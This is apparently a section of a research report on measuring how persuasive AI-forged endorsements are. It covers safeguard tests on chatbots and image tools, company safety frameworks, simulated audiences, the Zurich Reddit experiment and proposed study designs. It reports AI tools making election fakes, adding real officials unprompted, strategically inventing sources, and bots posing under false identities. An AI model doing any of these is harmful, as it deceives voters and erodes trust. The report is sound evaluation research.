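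This success may not carry over to forged endorsements. Norden was somewhat hopeful because false claims about elections repeat the same themes every cycle, but he stressed that chatbots might not keep rejecting them. A claim that a particular bishop endorsed a particular candidate last night is new, so no earlier fact-check would cover it.

Safeguards on images were much weaker. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool produced convincing false content, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Norden said each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which is too vague to compare the tools.

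The researchers repeated the image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind six image generators. The improvement Ahmed describes was at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT answered requests about election fraud with cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had occasionally produced before. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

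Earlier tests gave clearer rates. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four popular image tools created election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. A follow-up, *Fake Image Factories II*, found that Midjourney made misleading images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in half of the tests, despite the company's promise to block pictures of both men before the election. These tools have changed too much since then for the figures to describe current risk. The follow-up did involve the likenesses of real people, but a misleading picture of a candidate is an endorsement only if it shows him backing someone or something.

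The Brennan Center also asked chatbots whether the fake images were authentic. Most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves, and some credited the fakes to real photographers. Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies to put a digital label in the images their tools generate. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots don't look for these labels. Gemini was an exception in the tests Norden described. It read the labels, identified AI images more accurately, and told users when the evidence was inconclusive.

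A voter who doubts a forged endorsement may well ask a chatbot about it, so this is worth testing. But a digital label, like a visible one, doesn't show whether the endorser agreed, and a fabricated written quotation would carry no label. To tell the voter whether the endorsement is real, a chatbot would have to find out whether the supposed endorser had confirmed or denied it.

### Borrowed authority

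A few results suggest that image generators add trusted people or institutions that users didn't request. Norden said the tools in the Brennan Center's tests sometimes inserted government seals and real officials, which made the fakes more convincing. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for a picture of an MSNBC broadcast about an invented threat by Israel. The request named no presenter, but the image showed Nicolle Wallace, a real MSNBC anchor.

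This comes close to a synthetic endorsement, because the picture makes a journalist whom viewers may trust appear to vouch for a false story. But a single example can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show whether people would find the story more believable with Wallace in the picture than with an unknown presenter or no picture.

Refusal rates can't answer that question either, and they can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose testers ask two models for 100 forged endorsements each. One model makes 90 clips, and 20 percent of viewers believe them. The other makes 30, and 60 percent of viewers believe them. If 1,000 people see each clip, each model's clips would deceive 18,000 viewers, although the second model refused far more often. This comparison measures only whether viewers believe the clips, and the two groups might still differ in how far they changed their opinion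 of the candidate.

The conversation experiments measure changes in opinion, but they vary what the persuader argues, or whether the persuader is a human or an AI. They never attribute a message to a trusted public figure for one group and leave the same message unattributed for another. Hovland and Weiss came close in 1951, when they printed identical articles under different names. No published evaluation of a current AI model seems to make such a comparison using a convincing forgery.

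### Company and legal rules

Company policies partly explain the gap. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It now includes an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. According to King, this level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions". A person who watches a forged clip on social media isn't interacting with a model, so even a highly persuasive forgery would fall outside that description.

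OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the revised framework, it tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Most persuasion is gradual and leaves time for a reply, which supports the decision. That reasoning applies less well to a forged endorsement on the eve of a vote, because a denial after polling day can't change the result. The stronger argument for not tracking such forgeries is that nobody has shown they change enough votes to count as a severe risk.

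Investigations of misuse can catch things that pre-release tests miss. In October 2026, as Ahmed describes, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write copy for them. They aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. These investigations can show who is forging what, but they measure persuasion no better than refusal tests do, and a company can't monitor forgers who run an openly available model on their own computers.

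In 2024, Anthropic published an experiment that compared how persuasive arguments were when written by its Claude models and by people. Like the later conversation studies, it tested the strength of arguments, not the influence of a famous name. Anthropic also reports on misuse of its models after release. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites the company's September 2026 report as evidence that covert influence operations now use AI to hold conversations with the public.

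European rules cover manipulation more broadly. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that both documents define manipulation mainly by its outcome. They argue that tests should also examine how a model influences people, because its behaviour is easier to observe before release than its effects on society.

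That argument applies strongly to forged endorsements. Testers can find out before release whether a model will attribute an invented endorsement to a real person, which is deceptive even if nobody changes their vote. To show that the forgery would probably cause significant harm, they would need to estimate its effect on an audience, and none of these tests provides that estimate.

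## Study designs that would measure the endorsement risk

To measure how a forged endorsement affects an audience, researchers have to keep the message fixed and change only who appears to deliver it. The experiment proposed here would apply the design Hovland and Weiss used for printed articles to genuine and forged recordings. Most of its parts have precedents, but the combination is new. Cheaper tests of the model alone, and of simulated audiences, could help developers decide when to run the full experiment on a new model.

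### One message, several speakers

Participants would consider a fictional local ballot measure, such as a small tax to keep public libraries open on Sundays. Nearly all would receive the same 30-second argument for it from one of four speakers: a stranger, a celebrity they like, a leader of their own party or a leader of the other party. One leader from each party is enough, because each is an in-group leader for some participants and an out-group leader for others. To find a celebrity each participant likes, researchers could have participants rate many public figures in a separate survey a week earlier.

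Each speaker would appear in a genuine recording, in an AI forgery with the same words, and in a written report that quotes those words. That makes 12 groups of participants. A thirteenth group would read the argument unattributed, and a fourteenth would watch an unrelated video. The design takes the fictional measure and the pairing of real with forged videos from Amacher and colleagues, and the unrelated video from Chen and colleagues. Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues had already planned to test forged praise from a public figure whom participants like.

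Studies need a video of a stranger as a control because a video may hold attention better than plain text. If researchers compared a party leader's video only with an unattributed text, they could not separate the effect of the leader's reputation from the effect of seeing a face.

The experiment would measure four quantities, each the difference in support between two groups. The percentages in the table are invented.

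| Quantity | Groups compared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement effect | Own party leader's genuine video, minus a stranger's genuine video | 54% − 50% = 4 points |
| Forgery gap | Leader's genuine video, minus the forgery of it | 54% − 53% = 1 point |
| Label effect | Forgery with a label, minus the same forgery without one | 51% − 53% = −2 points |
| Uplift | Forgery made with the new model, minus one made with older tools | 53% − 52% = 1 point |

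Measuring the last two quantities requires two more groups, for a total of 16. Researchers could also ask the leader to record a denial, which they would show to another group.

Uplift is the hardest of the four to measure fairly. If one person makes both forgeries, the difference may only reflect his greater practice with one tool. A better design would randomly assign a few dozen people with ordinary computer skills to the new model or to older tools, give each a working day and the same budget, and show each participant a clip by one of these makers. The Irish team did this with one forger, a student they asked to make deepfakes at home. Recording the makers' time and spending would also give the production cost in the formula for changing one mind.

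### Change instead of ratings

Asking people how persuasive they found a clip would be cheaper, and companies have relied on such ratings. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI classed its o1 model as a medium persuasion risk based mainly on raters' opinions of its messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers only seven studies, whose outcomes range from attitude change to perceived effectiveness.

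Ratings would be especially misleading for endorsements. Someone who already wants libraries open on Sundays may give the clip the highest rating even though it didn't change their opinion. A singer's fans may rate her clip highly because they enjoyed watching her. People also misjudge what influences them, as Cohen's students did. The experiment should therefore ask people how they would vote and compare the answers between groups.

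The study should also measure behaviour. Participants could receive a $2 bonus and choose how much to give to a real charity that supports libraries. DeepMind's studies offered a similar choice with fictitious non-profits, but using a real charity avoids deceiving participants a second time.

### How many people

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

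where p is the share who support the measure and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, written as a proportion. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. With support near 50 percent and a difference of 2 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or 9,800. Halving the difference quadruples the number, to 39,200.

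Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking people's views beforehand and adjusting for them statistically, because much of the variation in final answers comes from opinions people already held. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r².

| Difference to detect | No earlier measure | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 6,272 | 3,528 |
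| 1 point | 39,200 | 25,088 | 14,112 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for a single yes-or-no question, so the earlier survey should ask several questions with finer scales. It should also take place days before the experiment and include other topics, because people who have just stated an opinion may repeat it to seem consistent.

At 3,528 people per group, all 16 groups would require about 56,000 participants, while the five groups needed to measure the four quantities would require 17,640. The smaller design is feasible, since Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited 19,145 people to compare seven AI models. But a five-group experiment of this size would have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting an uplift of 1 point. The part of the risk that comes from a new model is probably the smallest of the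 four quantities, so measuring it would require the most participants.

Some comparisons need fewer people because they can combine groups. To measure the average forgery gap across all four speakers, researchers would need only 882 people in each of the eight video groups. But if a forgery of an in-group leader raised support and one of an out-group leader lowered it, the two effects might cancel out in the average.

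Chen, Kalla and Le's experience is a good reason to test every comparison in the same experiment. Their chatbots raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate. They had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They had to use an estimate from their earlier study, which fell from 9.7 points to 5.9 when they adjusted it for differences between the two samples. A claim about uplift would be just as uncertain if it compared this year's forgeries with results from an earlier study of last year's forgeries.

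### One week and five weeks later

Follow-up surveys at one and five weeks would show how much of the effect lasts, but they need larger groups because people drop out and the effect shrinks. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 3,412 of 5,198 participants (66 percent) answered again after five weeks. If a 2-point effect fell to 1 point, 14,112 people per group would have to answer the last survey, even with a good earlier measure. At that response rate, about 21,500 per group would have to start. Researchers would probably have to limit the five-week survey to two or three groups.

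The immediate result matters most for a forgery released just before an election. The later surveys matter more for health claims, and they could reveal a sleeper effect in the group that saw a label.

### Testing the model alone

Developers can't run an experiment of this size for every release, but they can more often test whether a model will forge endorsements when asked, how convincing its forgeries are, and whether it invents endorsements nobody asked for.

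A refusal test should use matched requests, such as the same advertisement with no speaker, with an invented speaker, with a real person who has documented her consent, and with a real person who has not consented. Refusing only the last request indicates that the model has recognised the false attribution, while refusing all four may just reflect a general avoidance of politics.

Testers should report refusals separately from persuasiveness. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. The rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25, which fell to zero for the five most advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of five tests of open argument, but last or second to last on all three reliable tests of manipulation,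 partly because it refused to participate.

Some refusals are hard to spot because the model writes something other than what was asked. One of the tests asks a model to write misleading evidence for a false claim, using strategies such as an appeal to authority, and then checks whether another AI model believes the claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64 percent of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead of supporting it. When it did as asked, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. It may have agreed mostly to the easier claims, but its low overall score is still a poor measure of what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

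To test likeness, researchers would show genuine and forged clips of the same person to people who know that person well. They would subtract the share of forgeries viewers call real from the share of genuine clips they call real. This corrects for the many people who call almost any video real. A result of zero means viewers can't tell the forgeries from the genuine clips. Researchers should ask whether the clips are real only after measuring opinions, as Amacher and colleagues did, so that the question doesn't make viewers suspicious.

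### Invented endorsements in text

A chatbot told to argue for a policy might claim, without being asked, that a famous economist supports it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls this strategic fabrication of sources, and distinguishes it from quoting a real source out of context. An audit could count how often a model does each.

Software can do much of the counting in an endorsement audit. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) automatically extracted 12,681 checkable claims from 1,500 conversations, about two per chatbot message. An audit could adapt this method to extract every statement that attributes a view to a named person or organisation.

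Checking those statements is harder, because failing to find a quotation doesn't prove that nobody said it. A fictional ballot measure would largely solve this problem, because nobody has endorsed it and any endorsement the chatbot attributes to a real person must be invented. The audit should also include some real issues, in case the model detects that the fictional one is a test and invents fewer endorsements.

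An audit also needs a human comparison. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders tried to steer people towards an answer that was sometimes wrong. AI persuaders made false statements in 51 percent of conversations and human persuaders in 49 percent, so a chatbot's high rate of invention might be no worse than a human campaigner's. The researchers found misleading but technically true statements less often, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained one without also containing a false statement. They suggest that such statements may be harder to identify, so an audit would probably undercount quotations taken out of context.

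Even if testers find no invented endorsements in 1,500 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million persuasive conversations would contain about 2,000 invented endorsements.

### AI models as the audience

Many researchers now save time and money by asking AI models to respond as people would. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) offers a check on this practice because it tested persuasion on both people and an AI model. The lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics such as nuclear energy with AI models that tried to reverse their opinions. It then repeated the test on OpenAI's o4-mini, giving it starting opinions that matched the participants'.

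The simulated voters were much easier to persuade than the people. On average, 76 percent of them moved in the intended direction, compared with 51 percent of the people. The lab noted that the two audiences followed a similar trend, which suggests that a correction might make simulations useful. But across the nine models with results for both audiences, the two rankings of persuasiveness had a correlation of only about 0.5. GPT-4o ranked eighth with people, persuading 43.5 percent, and second with simulated voters, persuading 89.5 percent.

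Another weakness of the success rate is that it counts any movement in the intended direction. People who start at 1 on a scale from 1 to 10 can only stay there or move up, so some would count as persuaded even after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

The lab proposed a 60 percent success rate as an early warning line. Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it in tests with human participants. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 80 percent for all ten newer models in a later version of the same test, so the line no longer distinguishes among them. Of the ten, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 was the least successful at reversing opinions but the most successful at changing votes on ballot questions.

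### Do simulated people respond to sources?

In a study of endorsements, a simulated audience has to respond to the speaker as real people do. Hoq and Weninger (2026) tested something close to this in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. They took an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label, and asked three AI models to answer as each participant. The table shows how much more accurate people found headlines that favoured their own side than those that favoured the other, and how much of the variation in ratings the label explained.

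| Respondents | Own side minus other side (0–10 scale) | Variation explained by the label |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.00 | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2 did well, while the small Llama model ignored party loyalty and overreacted to the label. Without the human results, a developer could not have known which model to trust.

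Other comparisons are less encouraging. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. Comments with faulty reasoning scored 3.35 when people believed a human had written them and 2.53 when they believed an AI had. Three AI models gave similar ratings whether the comments were labeled as human or AI. The models were acting as judges rather than imitating people, so they may simply have judged better, but a model that judges only the logic would be a poor substitute for a voter who trusts her party's leader.

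*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models changed their answers most readily when other answers were attributed to experts, and that the expert label mattered more than how many sources agreed. A simulated audience might therefore react realistically to a forged endorsement from a cardiologist but hardly at all to one from a party leader.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, studied party loyalty more directly. They gave ten models the materials from four political experiments, some of which told participants where the parties stood. No model's answers closely matched how people's answers changed across the conditions. The main tests didn't assign the models a party to be loyal to, but further tests with demographic descriptions supported the same conclusion.

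Giving a model a detailed personality may not help it much in simulating how people change their beliefs. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched six models one to one with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. When the researchers told the models each person's starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias. Without that information, all six failed, and demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts. That difference matters for forged endorsements, which may leave most viewers unmoved and change a few people's minds completely.

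Evidence suggests that simulations are better at predicting which messages work best than at predicting how large the effects will be. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.85 with 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. But estimates that were all double the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them. Hoq and Weninger cite replications in which GPT-4 often produced larger effects than people did, and produced significant effects where the human studies had found none. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that a model simulating 176 Republican participants also overestimated how well its own rewriting of news would work.

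Researchers can therefore use simulated audiences to choose between draft messages and to find confusing questions before recruiting people, but they shouldn't use them to estimate how many votes a forged endorsement would win. They should also fix the model, the instructions and the analysis in advance, because otherwise someone could try many combinations until one gave the desired answer.

### The Zurich experiment

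University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part, in an experiment that became public in April 2025. Over about four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* (The Decoder) reports that some also posed as doctors and lawyers, and that the instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

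The comments used false identities to try to give an argument unearned authority, which is also the purpose of synthetic endorsements. They were not synthetic endorsements themselves, because the people were invented.

Swissinfo reports that the researchers presented the plan to a faculty committee for ethics review as one of four studies, and the only one with AI bots. A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had warned the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. The spokesperson added that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. After the forum's moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

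The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The question is important, but the experiment was poorly suited to answering it. Users marked 137 of the AI accounts' comments, under 8 percent, as having changed their view, so the reported success rates of 17 and 18 percent must use a different total. The reported results also don't separate comments that claimed a false identity from those that didn't, so they can't show whether the identities persuaded anyone. There were also less harmful methods available. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on the forum's users.

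### Consent and debriefing

An experiment on forged endorsements needs consent from the people it imitates as well as from its participants. Each speaker should approve every clip that imitates them and be free to withdraw it. The ballot measure should be fictional, but it should propose a policy the speaker really supports, so that participants don't leave with a false idea of the speaker's opinions. Participants should agree beforehand to a study that withholds some information until the end. Researchers should not share the clips outside the survey or run the study close to a real vote on a similar subject.

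These rules make the study less realistic. The forgeries would be licensed likenesses, though viewers wouldn't know that. On the label, researchers could truthfully say only that the leader did not record the video, not that he doesn't support the measure, so it might work less well than a label on a real forgery. Public figures who agree to take part may also be less partisan, or less admired, than those a forger would choose.

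If researchers debrief everyone about the forgery immediately, the follow-up surveys can't measure how long its effect lasts. Researchers could instead tell a random half of participants immediately and the other half after five weeks, having obtained consent for the delay. The delay is easier to defend for a fictional library tax than for a vaccine or an investment because the stakes are lower.

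Researchers should also test whether the debriefing worked by comparing debriefed participants, a week later, with people who never saw the clip. If the two groups' opinions still differ by more than a limit set in advance, the researchers should contact the debriefed participants again with a fuller explanation. They also need to debrief people who drop out. At the dropout rate in Chen and colleagues' study, a third of participants would never see an explanation that appeared only at the end of the last survey.

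### Deciding whether to release a model

A new model can change how much a forgery costs to make and how many viewers believe it, but the effect on those who believe it depends mostly on the speaker, the audience and the contest. Developers could therefore share the cost of one large experiment to measure this effect, and run only the likeness test and a production-cost test on each new model. They would need to repeat the large experiment occasionally, because more vivid forgeries might also have a larger effect on the people who believe them.

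A company should set its decision rule before it sees the results. Suppose it decides that an uplift of more than 1.5 percentage points would require stronger safeguards, such as proof of consent before the model imitates a real person. An experiment with 3,528 people per group and a good baseline measure then finds an uplift of 0.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.9. This result is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because the interval extends above the 1.5-point limit. The company should then add the safeguards or recruit more people. Basing the rule on the top of the interval also removes the incentive to run studies too small to detect an effect.

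How much weight to give a model's refusals depends on how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and strengthen its safeguards later. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards, so the decision to release it should rest on what the model can do without them. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that developers can measure this by testing a model before its final safety training.

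| Test | What it could contribute to the decision | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched requests | Whether ordinary users can get a forged endorsement | Users who bypass the safeguards, and the effect on viewers |
| Likeness test | How many viewers would take a forgery for real | Whether believing it changes their opinion |
| Audit of invented endorsements | How often a chatbot makes up support in conversation | Rare inventions, and forgeries that users request |
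| Simulated audience | Which messages to test on people first | The size of the effect, and perhaps party loyalty |
| Randomised experiment | The four quantities, for the speakers who agreed to take part | Small uplifts, and speakers who would never consent |

None of these tests measures exposure, because every participant sees the clip. A developer would have to estimate it from advertising prices and the reach of past forgeries.
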